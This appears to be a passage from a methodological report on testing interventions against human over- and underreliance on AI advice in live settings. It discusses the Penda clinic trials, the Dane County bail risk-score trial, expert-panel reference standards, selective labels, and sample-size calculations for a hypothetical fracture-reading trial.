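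The reassurance did not help, as workers who received it behaved like the other observed workers. Some said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. They may have been right to worry about being judged for using the AI. When Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalized three switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Yet rating someone highly only made the rater more likely to be paired with that person, and the rater's bonus depended only on how many correct answers the pair gave.

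Almog's model describes this as a shift in the point at which people accept advice. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − λ

with λ equal to zero. If an evaluator penalizes reliance on the AI, λ is the size of that penalty, measured in accuracy. The rehired workers' evaluations imply a λ of about 0.36. Someone who expected a penalty that large would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of, although the AI was right 85% of the time.

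The same model suggests a risk in Penda's approach. If managers reward people for agreeing with the AI, λ becomes negative, and people can be expected to accept advice even when they are more likely to be right than the AI. Being observed can therefore cause underreliance or overreliance, depending on what the observer rewards. To improve decisions, a hospital would have to reward clinicians for overruling bad advice as well as for following good advice, so someone would have to check whether the advice was good.

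The Upwork workers were doing a paid job of a kind they often do, with a real chance of further work. But the images came from a research collection with known labels, so nobody needed the workers' answers and a mistake harmed no one. The experiment shows that concern for reputation can affect how people use AI, but the effect could be larger or smaller in a hospital, where colleagues know each other and an error may injure a patient.

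### What these studies did and did not randomize

To isolate a debiasing intervention in live work, researchers must give everyone the same AI and randomly give only some people the intervention. The field studies differ in how close they come:

| Study | What changed | Did everyone have the same AI? | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, main comparison | Access to AI Consult | No | Yes |
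| Korom and colleagues, active deployment | Coaching, monitoring and praise | Yes, apart from software fixes | No, before and after |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Access to AI Consult | No | Yes |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Information on the pricing screen | Yes | No |
| Almog | Observation, and reassurance about it | Yes | Yes |
| Bach and colleagues | Nothing in live use; doctors discussed a prototype | Yes | No |

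None of these six comparisons randomly tested a forcing function, a warning or a confidence cue on live decisions. Almog's experiment comes closest. It randomized the reassurance among people with the same AI to try to reduce underreliance, but this failed. His main comparison tested a cause of underreliance, not a remedy. Other teams may have run a trial that isolates one of these interventions.

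The Penda trial cannot isolate the effect of a debiasing intervention. Its red alerts interrupt clinicians and make them reconsider a decision, but the control group had neither the interruption nor the AI's advice. Clinicians might have written better notes after a pop-up that merely asked them to check their work.

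## How to tell whether a real decision was correct

If Penda had randomly warned only some of its clinicians about AI errors, the comparison would have isolated the warning's effect, but researchers would still have needed to know which decisions were right. In real work, unlike in a vignette, nobody knows the right answer at the time, and sometimes nobody can ever find out. For example, when a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released.

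A decision can also be reasonable when it is made and still turn out badly. A doctor who sends home a patient with a 1% risk of a heart attack has probably decided well, even if the patient then has one. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference standard, the judgment or later fact against which they score a decision. They can ask experts, insert cases with known answers, wait for outcomes, or use randomization when some outcomes can't be observed.

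### Expert panels

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a live study of an AI that reads heart tracings, used a typical panel. Five experienced emergency specialists reread the tracings without knowing the study arm, the AI's output, the patient's symptoms and treatment, or the outcome. If at least three agreed on an answer, it became the reference standard. A cardiologist settled cases without a majority and checked a random sample of those the panel had judged negative.

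In research on overreliance, it is essential to hide the AI's advice from the expert panel, because it can mislead experts too. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes incorporation bias, in which a test looks too accurate because the panel used its result to decide the right diagnosis. If a panel sees the AI's advice and accepts some of its errors, clinicians who made the same errors are marked right and those who caught them are marked wrong, so a successful debiasing intervention could appear harmful.

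Complete blinding is often impossible. The protocol *Nurse-Led Sepsis Scoring System for Adult Febrile Neutropenia* states that its reviewers may see information they are supposed to ignore, because it is in the same record as the information they need. A clinician's note may also mention the AI or answer a question that appeared in only one arm. Someone outside the panel can delete such clues, and researchers can then ask the panel to guess each case's arm. If the guesses are better than chance, the blinding has failed.

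Researchers also need to measure how far experts agree. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, two panels of three experts divided the patients between them, but both judged the same 20 so that the researchers could compare their answers. Simple percentages can be misleading when errors are uncommon, so researchers often use kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

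Suppose two reviewers each find an error in 10% of cases and agree on 90% of cases. Two people who marked 10% of cases at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

Training can help reviewers agree more often. In *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients Under Investigation*, reviewers practised with experts on at least five model cases, then practised in groups, and then worked through ten more cases until their judgments were consistent. Two reviewers examined each real case, and experts rechecked every tenth case.

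The panel will still make some mistakes, and they make a real benefit look smaller. Suppose a panel recognizes 80% of wrong decisions but also judges 10% of right ones to be wrong. If an intervention reduces wrong decisions from 20% to 15%, the panel will report a fall from 24% to 20.5%, or 3.5 points instead of 5. If the panel's error rates are the same in both arms, its mistakes won't make an ineffective intervention look beneficial.

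Better notes can break that condition. Suppose another intervention changes no decisions but prompts clinicians to explain themselves more fully, so the panel wrongly criticizes only 5% of right decisions instead of 10%. The reported error rate falls from 24% to 20%. This 4-point drop is larger than the 3.5-point drop the panel reported for a real improvement in the previous example. The better ratings in the Penda trial could also reflect fuller notes rather than better decisions.

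Presentation can sway experts in other ways. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* suggests that it may have contributed to disagreement on the MEDAL trial's panel. A standard summary sheet reduces the influence of writing style, but it can't include a symptom the clinician never recorded. A stronger remedy is to have a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients. The panel can then use those findings to judge the first clinician's actions, such as a prescription or referral, without reading the reasons for them.

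Experts who know how a case ended may also think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Researchers can avoid this hindsight bias by asking the expert panel for two judgments. The panel first decides whether the action was reasonable given what the clinician could have known, and records its answer. It then learns the outcome and decides what was wrong with the patient. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* recommends checking the panel by comparing its diagnoses with what happened later. Such checks will matter more as AI improves, because a panel that is less accurate than the AI will count some of the AI's correct advice as wrong.

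### Known cases inserted into live work

Airports can test screeners during real work using cases where the correct answer is known. With threat image projection, software occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the system as American aviation officials were introducing it, and many airports worldwide now use it.

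The inserted threats both test and train screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Researchers can also use the records to study working conditions. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* considers how long people should screen bags without a break. The European Union limits this to 20 minutes, although little is known about how performance changes over time.

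The test can fail if screeners recognize the inserted images. According to the study of realism, a threat may seem to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, lie at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag, or look unnaturally distorted. A screener who notices these signs will find a larger share of the fictional bombs than of the real ones, and the airport will overestimate its security. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the effect of such flaws by giving security officers a simulated task with images from an international airport.

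Inserted cases can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets, raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects in each image when targets appear in about 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. Airports benefit from inserting fictional threats, because these keep screeners alert to real ones. But this change in behaviour is a problem for researchers who want to know how people respond to an AI that is seldom wrong. If an AI errs in one case in 50 and researchers add one error for every 50 real cases, they nearly double the error rate, from 2% to 3.9%.

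A trial can limit this distortion by inserting only a few cases, using the same number in both arms, and withholding feedback until the end, since feedback is also an intervention. With so few inserted cases per person, the results can describe the whole group but not individuals. The comparison between arms is fair, but it applies to people who see somewhat more errors than usual.

Showing a screener a fictional bomb is also much safer than giving a doctor wrong AI advice about a real patient. If the screener misses the fictional bomb, there is no bomb on the plane, but a misled doctor could harm the patient. Researchers should therefore insert an entire case wherever they can. For example, they could take an old mammogram on which the hospital's AI missed a cancer and add it, with the AI's original output, to a radiologist's list for the day. No current patient would depend on the reading.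 This works for jobs that consist of reading images or files, but not for consultations where a doctor sees the patient in person.

Reading even an old scan takes time from real patients, so the number of inserted scans must be small. The software also has to stop the radiologist's reading from entering a medical record or triggering a letter to the woman in the image. Radiologists should agree beforehand to receive inserted cases without knowing when they will appear. Asking permission will make some of them more vigilant, but staff could stop trusting a hospital that tests them secretly.

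Inserting wrong advice into a current patient's case requires much stronger protection. Both the patient and the clinician would have to consent. An independent clinician who knows the right answer would have to follow the case in real time, and the system would have to display a message revealing the error before anyone acts on the decision. If the message doesn't appear, the software should block the order. An ethics committee should exclude any error that could do harm within minutes. Even with these safeguards, clinicians who know that some advice is deliberately false may start to reject good advice about other patients. Researchers can use old cases instead, so it is hard to see what they could learn from current ones that would justify this risk.

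### Later outcomes

For many decisions, researchers can wait to see the outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the case notes, and it is usually what patients or the public care about. But it is weak evidence about any single decision, because good decisions sometimes end badly. Outcomes are more useful for comparing large randomized groups, because luck and other outside causes should affect each group about equally.

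The wait can be longer than decision-makers will accept. Dane County in Wisconsin randomized a risk score for newly arrested people from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December memo, announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final results came four years later, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), and showed no effect on new crime. Researchers can get an answer sooner by measuring an earlier outcome, such as a return visit within two weeks, but only if that outcome reliably predicts later ones.

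A more basic problem is that the decision may have little effect on the outcome. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the bail decision changed whether someone committed a new offence or missed court for only about 5% of the people arrested in Dane County. If so, even a perfect risk score could barely have reduced crime. Before choosing an outcome, researchers should therefore estimate how much it would change if every decision were right. An outcome closer to the decision, such as whether a biopsy confirms a suspected cancer, may work better.

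Outcomes may also be too rare to show a difference, as with the 2% treatment failure rate at Penda. Combining several bad outcomes gives researchers more events to count. But if minor events greatly outnumber serious ones, the combined result mostly reflects the minor events.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Follow-up also fails when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. We can see whether a released person reoffends, but not whether a detained person would have. This is called the selective labels problem. Doctors know it as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the distortion that arises when only selected patients get the definitive test. A hospital that counts only confirmed diagnoses will miss disease in patients who were never tested.

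One solution is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores predictions against the real outcome where there is one and against experts' estimates where there isn't. Other researchers compare lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases, because lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have detained.

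Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomized trial can avoid this guesswork. They call a detention wrongful if the person would not have reoffended after release, and a release wrongful if the person does reoffend. Researchers can count wrongful releases directly. They can't count wrongful detentions, but they can work out the difference in their number between the trial's two arms.

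The reasoning starts with everyone who would not reoffend if released. The judge either releases or detains each of them, so in each arm:

people released who do not reoffend + wrongful detentions = everyone who would not reoffend if released

Nobody knows the total on the right. But the judge's decision doesn't affect who belongs to this group, and randomization makes its share the same in both arms, apart from chance. If one arm has more people who are released and do not reoffend, it must therefore have equally many fewer wrongful detentions:

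change in wrongful detentions = −(change in people released who do not reoffend)

The version published in 2025 omits the minus sign in the sentence before its main theorem, but the theorem itself is correct.

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without a risk score and 1,000 with one, and *N* people in each arm would not reoffend if released:

| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
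| Released, did not reoffend | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Released, reoffended (wrongful releases) | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Detained | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| Wrongful detentions | *N* − 600 | *N* − 620 | −20 |

*N* could be anything from 620 to 850, so there may have been between 20 and 250 wrongful detentions without the score. Whatever *N* is, the score reduced wrongful detentions by 20 and wrongful releases by 10, so judges made 30 fewer wrong decisions.

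An ordinary comparison would show 10 fewer detentions and 10 fewer people reoffending. It would not show that judges detained 20 fewer people who would not have reoffended and 10 more who would have. Because researchers know the change in each kind of error, they can also weight the two kinds differently.

### The Dane County trial

The score in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which is much simpler than current AI. It assigns points for an arrested person's criminal history and age to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The county's own rules turn these scores into a recommendation. Judges could require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a promise to return that costs nothing. Some people pay bail and go home, while others who get a signature bond stay in jail for another reason, so in this trial the method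 counts unnecessary cash bail, not wrongful detention.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the score only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published preliminary counts for 1,891 people:

| | Without score (943 people) | With score (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
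| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

By the same calculation as before, unnecessary cash bail fell by about 7 cases per 1,000, and signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by about 11. The estimated total is 17 fewer errors per 1,000 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding), but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 90 fewer to 55 more.

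Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed slightly updated data and adjusted for the characteristics of the people arrested. They also found no significant change in either kind of error. If the raw counts are a guide, the data could not rule out an improvement of 5 percentage points, which would be a good result for most debiasing interventions, although the researchers call their estimates relatively precise. The sample was about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the analysis as an illustration of their method.

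The score influenced judges. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had. Griffin and colleagues report that, in the full trial, people with the second-highest score for new crime received a signature bond 45% of the time when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of people committed a new crime when judges saw the score and 27% when they did not, so a researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that the score was a success despite the similar crime rates.

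The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone. When the score recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range for how well the score would have done by itself, but the range showed that following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. The researchers found the judges' own decisions preferable if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

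### What the method assumes

The groups must be comparable, which randomization ensures on average. The intervention must also affect outcomes only through the decision. For example, a person given a signature bond must behave the same way whether or not the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if a judge told people their scores and this changed their behaviour.

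In Dane County, the score could also have affected outcomes without changing the type of bond. According to Griffin and colleagues, prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, and its recommendation covered supervision as well as bail. Suppose the score led judges to order closer supervision for some people with signature bonds, and this kept them out of trouble. The analysis records only the type of bond, so the effect of supervision would look like the effect of better bail decisions.

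One case must also not affect another. The same judges decided cases with and without the score, so they could have applied what they learned from it to cases where they didn't have it. That would make the two arms more alike and hide part of the effect. The researchers counted only each person's first arrest to make such influence less likely, but a judge could still carry what they learned from one person's case to another's.

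The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. The method calls cash bail correct if the person would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented that crime. If bail changed the behavior of only about 5% of people in Dane County, many of these "correct" decisions prevented no crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups people by what they would do under each decision: those whom bail would stop from offending, those who would offend under either decision, those who would offend under neither, and those whom bail would cause to offend.

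This richer comparison requires the stronger assumption that researchers can account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. This assumption is more plausible in the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analyse, where judges decided 9,855 cases from files that the researchers also obtained. In Dane County, lawyers could give the judge information at the hearing that the researchers did not have.

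### Randomizing a debiasing step

The same calculation works if everyone has the AI and researchers randomize a debiasing step instead. For example, all judges could see a risk score, but in a random half of cases they would have to record their own decision before seeing it. Researchers would then count how many released people committed a new offence and how many did not, and compare these counts between the two halves.

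They can learn more by dividing the cases according to the AI's advice. Suppose the AI recommends detention for 300 of the 1,000 people in each arm and release for the other 700:

| AI's advice | What happened | Without step | With step | What the change means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Released, did not reoffend | 90 | 125 | Judges rejected 35 more wrong recommendations |
| Detain | Released, reoffended | 40 | 45 | Judges rejected 5 more right recommendations |
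| Release | Released, did not reoffend | 510 | 495 | Judges rejected 15 more right recommendations |
| Release | Released, reoffended | 110 | 95 | Judges rejected 15 more wrong recommendations |

Judges rejected 50 more wrong recommendations and 20 more right ones, so they made 30 fewer wrong decisions. In the break-even formula, *p* · *a* is 5 percentage points and (1 − *p*) · *b* is 2. Researchers can therefore measure the effects on overreliance and underreliance without knowing which detained people would have reoffended. But they still don't know *p*, the AI's error rate, so they can't calculate *a* or *b*, or predict the effect where that rate is different.

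In medicine, the method suits choices such as whether to admit a patient or send them home, provided researchers can follow up everyone who goes home. It would need further work to handle a choice among ten drugs. Researchers also need to take particular care with the assumption that the step affects patients only through the decision. For example, a doctor who has to stop and think may give clearer instructions about when to come back. Suppose this prevents 10 patients from deteriorating at home without changing who is discharged. The calculation would then show 10 fewer wrongful discharges and 10 fewer unnecessary admissions, a false gain of 20 correct decisions. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the step changed anything else, such as discharge instructions, follow-up appointments or the length of the visit.

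## Designing a field trial of a debiasing intervention

Suppose a group of hospitals is about to introduce an AI that tells emergency doctors whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The hospitals' managers want to know whether doctors would make fewer mistakes if they had to record their own reading before seeing the AI's answer. This invented case is deliberately easy to study. There are only two possible answers, and a specialist rereads every image within days without seeing the AI's output, providing a reference standard. Even so, the trial would need tens of thousands of decisions, because the AI is wrong only 4% of the time.

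### What to compare

Doctors in both arms should use the same version of the same AI, and only one arm should have the debiasing step. If the control arm had no AI, like Penda's, researchers could not separate the effect of the step from the effect of the AI's advice. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem in their nudge trial by giving both arms identical recommendations.

It is harder to ensure that both arms get identical advice in live work. The fracture AI gives the same answer whatever the doctor does, but a chatbot's answer depends on the question, and AI Consult's alerts depend on the clinician's notes. A debiasing step that makes clinicians write fuller notes could therefore help patients by reducing the AI's mistakes, without making clinicians better at using its advice. To separate these effects, researchers can also run the AI in the background on the same standard input in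 both arms, such as everything in the record when the visit began, without showing clinicians the answer. They can then classify each case by whether that answer was right.

A third arm without AI is useful if the hospitals might still decide against the AI. If they will keep the AI whatever the trial finds, a third arm only takes decisions away from the main comparison. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people did better without the AI than with it, which a trial that only compared the AI with and without a warning would have missed. The third arm can be small if the AI makes a large difference. If doctors were wrong in 5% of cases without the AI and 2% with it, the formula below gives about 590 decisions per arm, before any allowance for differences between doctors.

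To find out why the step works, researchers would need an extra trial arm in which people only pause, the baseline described earlier for forcing functions.

### Four tests in order

*AI as an intervention* points out that randomized trials are expensive and recommends getting as much as possible out of existing data and silent trials beforehand. For a debiasing intervention, that suggests the following sequence:

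| Test | What researchers learn | Reason to go on | Reason to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases with the AI's own errors | How much more wrong and right advice doctors reject | A net benefit is plausible at a realistic error rate | The step mostly makes doctors distrust the AI |
| Silent run | How often the AI is wrong about current patients | The error rate is above the break-even rate | The AI errs too rarely for the step to help |
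| Small live pilot | Whether the step works on a busy shift | Doctors complete it properly and quickly | Doctors bypass it, or it delays urgent care |
| Randomized trial | Whether decisions improve | Adopt the step if the benefit outweighs the harm and the time | Drop it if the results rule out a worthwhile benefit |

For the test on past cases, researchers run the AI on old X-rays for which they know the right answer. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, they need about 5,000 images to find 200 that it gets wrong. Doctors then read a mix of these 200 images and images that the AI gets right, with or without the extra step. The results show how much more often doctors reject wrong advice (*a*) and right advice (*b*) when they use the extra step.

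Suppose *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is 1. The break-even error rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, so at an error rate of 4% the step would make doctors less accurate overall. It would be worth pursuing only if following wrong advice does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, since (0.96 × 1) / (0.04 × 10) = 2.4. Before they see the results, the hospitals should decide whether they accept that ratio.

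In a silent run, the AI analyses new cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers compared the AI's output with what happened later. Because the output couldn't influence care, local managers could approve the work as a service evaluation. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent run can also expose technical faults and slow responses, but it can't show how the AI changes people's workload or decisions.

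If the fracture AI is wrong on 40 of 1,000 images in the silent run, its true error rate is probably between about 3% and 5%. Researchers can also silently test a confidence cue, such as a traffic light. Suppose the light would have turned red for 24 of the 40 wrong answers and 48 of the 960 right ones. It would flag 60% of the errors, but two out of three red lights would appear beside correct advice. A hospital that already uses an AI can't hide the AI's answers, but experts can check a random sample of them.

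Researchers have to work out many details of a silent run themselves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found no formal guidance for such runs in health care, and inconsistent terms and reporting. For example, researchers have to decide what to do when the AI correctly finds a fracture that the doctor missed. Somebody outside the treating team should promptly check disagreements between the AI and the doctor, because researchers can't leave a patient untreated to keep the AI's answer hidden.

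The pilot is the first time doctors use the step with real patients. According to *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey et al., 2022), the purpose of such early studies is to check performance, safety and human factors on a small scale before a larger trial. A pilot is too small to show whether the step improves decisions. If 20 doctors read 90 X-rays each, they will meet wrong advice about 72 times, or 36 in each arm. The estimate of the step's effect on how often doctors catch wrong advice would be uncertain by about 23 percentage points in either direction.

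A pilot can show whether the step appears before the AI's answer, how long it takes, and whether doctors give a real answer or press the same key every time. The hospitals could require, for example, that the step works in 95% of cases and adds no more than 15 seconds on average. A pilot might have caught the fault that delayed some of Penda's early alerts.

### Randomizing decisions, people or sites

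Agweyu and colleagues ruled out randomizing individual patients in the Penda trial because clinicians could not realistically avoid carrying what they learned with the AI into their work without it. A debiasing step creates the same risk. Doctors who record their own reading for half of their X-rays may start to form one for all of them, and this contamination would hide part of the benefit.

| What researchers randomize | Interventions it suits | Contamination | Learning |
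|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Prompts, cues and delays on the screen | High, because the same person works both ways | Habits spread from one arm to the other |
| Each person | Training, and most changes to the screen | Moderate, because colleagues talk and share patients | Researchers can see the effect grow or fade in each arm |
| Each site | Coaching, team rules and feedback from managers | Low, unless staff move between sites | The whole team learns together |
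| The date each site starts | Changes that every site will eventually get | Low at first, but news may reach sites that are still waiting | Learning is hard to separate from other changes over time |

Randomizing people reduces contamination but doesn't remove it. Penda's clinicians worked in separate consulting rooms and used personal logins, so the control group couldn't normally see the AI's advice. But they shared clinics with clinicians who could, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that conversations between the two groups may have made the AI look less effective than it was.

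Randomizing sites prevents most such exchanges, but it needs many more decisions, as the next calculation shows. With only a few hospitals in each arm, one unusual hospital could also distort the comparison.

In a staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge design, every hospital begins without the step and adopts it on a randomly chosen date. Managers who want the step everywhere may find this easier to accept. However, more hospitals have the step as time passes, so researchers must separate its effect from everything else that changes in those months. For example, if the developer replaces the AI halfway through, the later results will reflect a different error rate and perhaps different responses. By the end, every hospital has the step, so researchers can no longer check whether its effect has faded by comparing hospitals with and without it at the same time.

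### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose that doctors catch half of the AI's errors without the step and 60% with it, and that they make no mistakes when the AI is right. With wrong advice in 4% of cases, the share of decisions that are wrong falls from 2.0% (4% × 0.5) to 1.6% (4% × 0.4). The standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)] / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)²

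Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives about 17,300 decisions per arm. The difference between the arms is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. With the same catch rates, the trial would need about 23,200 decisions per arm if the AI were wrong 3% of the time and about 13,800 if it were wrong 5% of the time.

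If researchers randomize doctors, they need more decisions, because 90 readings by one careful doctor tell them less than 90 readings by different doctors. They multiply *n* by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of decisions per doctor, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in errors that comes from lasting differences between doctors. With 90 decisions per doctor and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 2.78, so each arm needs about 48,000 decisions from about 535 doctors. Following the same doctors for longer helps only a little. Even with unlimited X-rays from each doctor, the trial would need about 350 doctors per arm. By comparison, the Penda trial had 103 clinical officers in total.

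An ICC of 0.02 is a cautious assumption for this example. If every doctor faced the same 4% of wrong advice, the ICC could reach 0.02 only if about half of the doctors caught every error and the rest caught none. It could also be that high if the AI does much worse on some doctors' patients than on others'. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. With that ICC, the fracture trial would need only about 26,000 decisions per arm. Researchers should estimate the ICC from the hospitals' own records before choosing a sample size.

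Randomizing hospitals requires a much larger sample. If each hospital contributes 2,000 decisions and the ICC between hospitals is only 0.005, the design effect is about 11, and the trial needs about 95 hospitals in each arm.

Randomizing each decision avoids most of this penalty, because every doctor contributes to both arms and differences between doctors largely cancel out. But if half of the benefit carries over to X-rays without the step, the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points and the trial needs about 66,000 decisions per arm. Randomizing doctors takes 48,000, so randomizing decisions is better only if less than about 40% of the benefit carries over. With the smaller design effect of 1.5, that limit falls to about 20%.

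Experiments with planted errors look very cheap by comparison. If half of the advice is wrong, a change in the catch rate from 50% to 60% needs about 385 cases with wrong advice, or 770 decisions per arm before clustering. Part of that saving comes from looking only at cases in which the AI is wrong, though a field trial can make the same comparison if experts check all of the AI's answers. The numbers per arm before clustering are:

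| What researchers compare | 4% of advice wrong | 50% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate when the AI is wrong | 9,600 | 770 |
| Errors across all decisions | 17,300 | 1,090 |

Measuring the catch rate takes fewer decisions but leaves out any harm the step does when the AI is right. In the fracture example, the step prevents four errors per 1,000 decisions. It would cause just as many if it led doctors to reject an extra 0.42% of the AI's right answers. If doctors already reject 5% of those answers, researchers would need about 46,500 decisions per arm to detect the increase. These existing mistakes would also raise the number of decisions needed per arm to detect a 0.4-point fall in the overall error rate, from 17,300 to about 60,500.

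The Penda trial could set a target of 9,000 patients because its researchers planned to detect a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Later simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect effects on rare outcomes such as hospitalization and death.

### Making the trial smaller

Enriched sampling can reduce the number of cases a trial needs by concentrating on those where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers use the AI's confidence score to select a tenth of the X-rays, and the AI is wrong on 30% of them. With the same catch rates, the intervention would reduce doctors' error rate in this group from 15% to 12%, and the trial would need only about 2,030 of these X-rays per arm before adjusting for clustering.

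Doctors would still have to read about 20,300 X-rays per arm to produce that many doubtful ones, so the trial would not finish sooner. Experts would have fewer cases to review, and doctors would have fewer to spend extra time on. But the hospitals would learn nothing about the quarter of the AI's errors that fall outside the group. The AI is confident when it makes these errors, so doctors may be especially likely to accept them.

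Researchers can keep every case in the trial and have experts review only a sample. Experts might check every doubtful X-ray and a random tenth of the rest, with each X-ray in that tenth counted ten times in the analysis. The estimate is less precise than if experts checked every X-ray, because a single error in the random tenth also counts ten times. Researchers should choose cases for review using only information available before the doctor's decision. If experts checked only cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the intervention itself would change which cases they reviewed.

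Inserting old X-rays that the AI got wrong would shorten the trial, but with the distortion already described for inserted cases.

Using a process measure can make the trial much smaller still. Suppose doctors compare the X-ray with an earlier image in 40% of cases, and the step raises this to 50%. Researchers need only about 385 decisions per arm to detect that change, but the measure doesn't show whether the extra checking helped anyone. Agweyu and colleagues think the better notes at Penda may eventually lead to better outcomes, but their 14-day follow-up may have been too short to show it.

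Process measures are more useful alongside decision errors, because together they help explain why an intervention didn't reduce mistakes. If doctors check more images but make just as many mistakes, the intervention has changed their behaviour without giving them a reason to reject wrong advice. If they don't check more images, the intervention didn't change their behaviour as intended.

Existing records can make each decision cheaper to study, as insurance claims did for *Night Shift*, but they don't reduce the number of decisions a trial needs. They are useful only if they show whether a decision was right. When selective labels hide some outcomes, researchers need to use one of the methods for estimating the errors they can't observe.

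### What to record

For each decision, the software should store the AI's answer, the doctor's final answer and, once the specialist has reread the image, the right answer. For each arm, these answers give the eight counts that show how doctors respond to right and wrong advice. Only doctors in the arm with the extra step record a first reading, so reliance measures that require a first answer cannot be used to compare the arms.

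Short delays add up, so fifteen extra seconds on each of 48,000 X-rays takes 200 hours of doctors' time. In the Penda trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms, and 95% of surveyed patients thought the length was about right. But a small delay in one task may not show in the length of the whole consultation, so the software should time the step itself as well. It should also record how many patients were waiting, because a step that works on a quiet morning may fail when the department is full.

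Experienced doctors may gain less from the step because they already catch more errors, or they may gain more because they use it better. Detecting a difference between experienced and less experienced doctors takes roughly four times as many decisions as detecting the average effect, if the two groups are equally large and the difference is as large as that effect. Researchers should therefore name one comparison by experience in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

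It is just as hard to tell whether the benefit fades over several months. With 17,300 decisions per arm, researchers could compare the effect in the first and second halves of the trial, but their estimate of the change would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The step's whole effect on the catch rate is 10 points, so the effect could disappear without the researchers being sure. They can detect a decline sooner with a process measure, such as time spent on the step. They could also switch the step off for a random half of the doctors who have used it for six months. If those doctors still catch as many errors as colleagues who have the step, they have learned a habit and may no longer need the prompt.

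The researchers should keep the AI unchanged during the trial if they can. The Penda team specified the release of GPT-4o, fixed its settings and kept its instructions under version control, but still described the results as a benchmark for that time. If the developer has to update the AI, for example to fix a security problem, the researchers need to record the date of each change and separate the results by version.

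They should also record any harm to patients, including treatment delayed because a doctor rejected a correct answer.

### Stopping rules and consent

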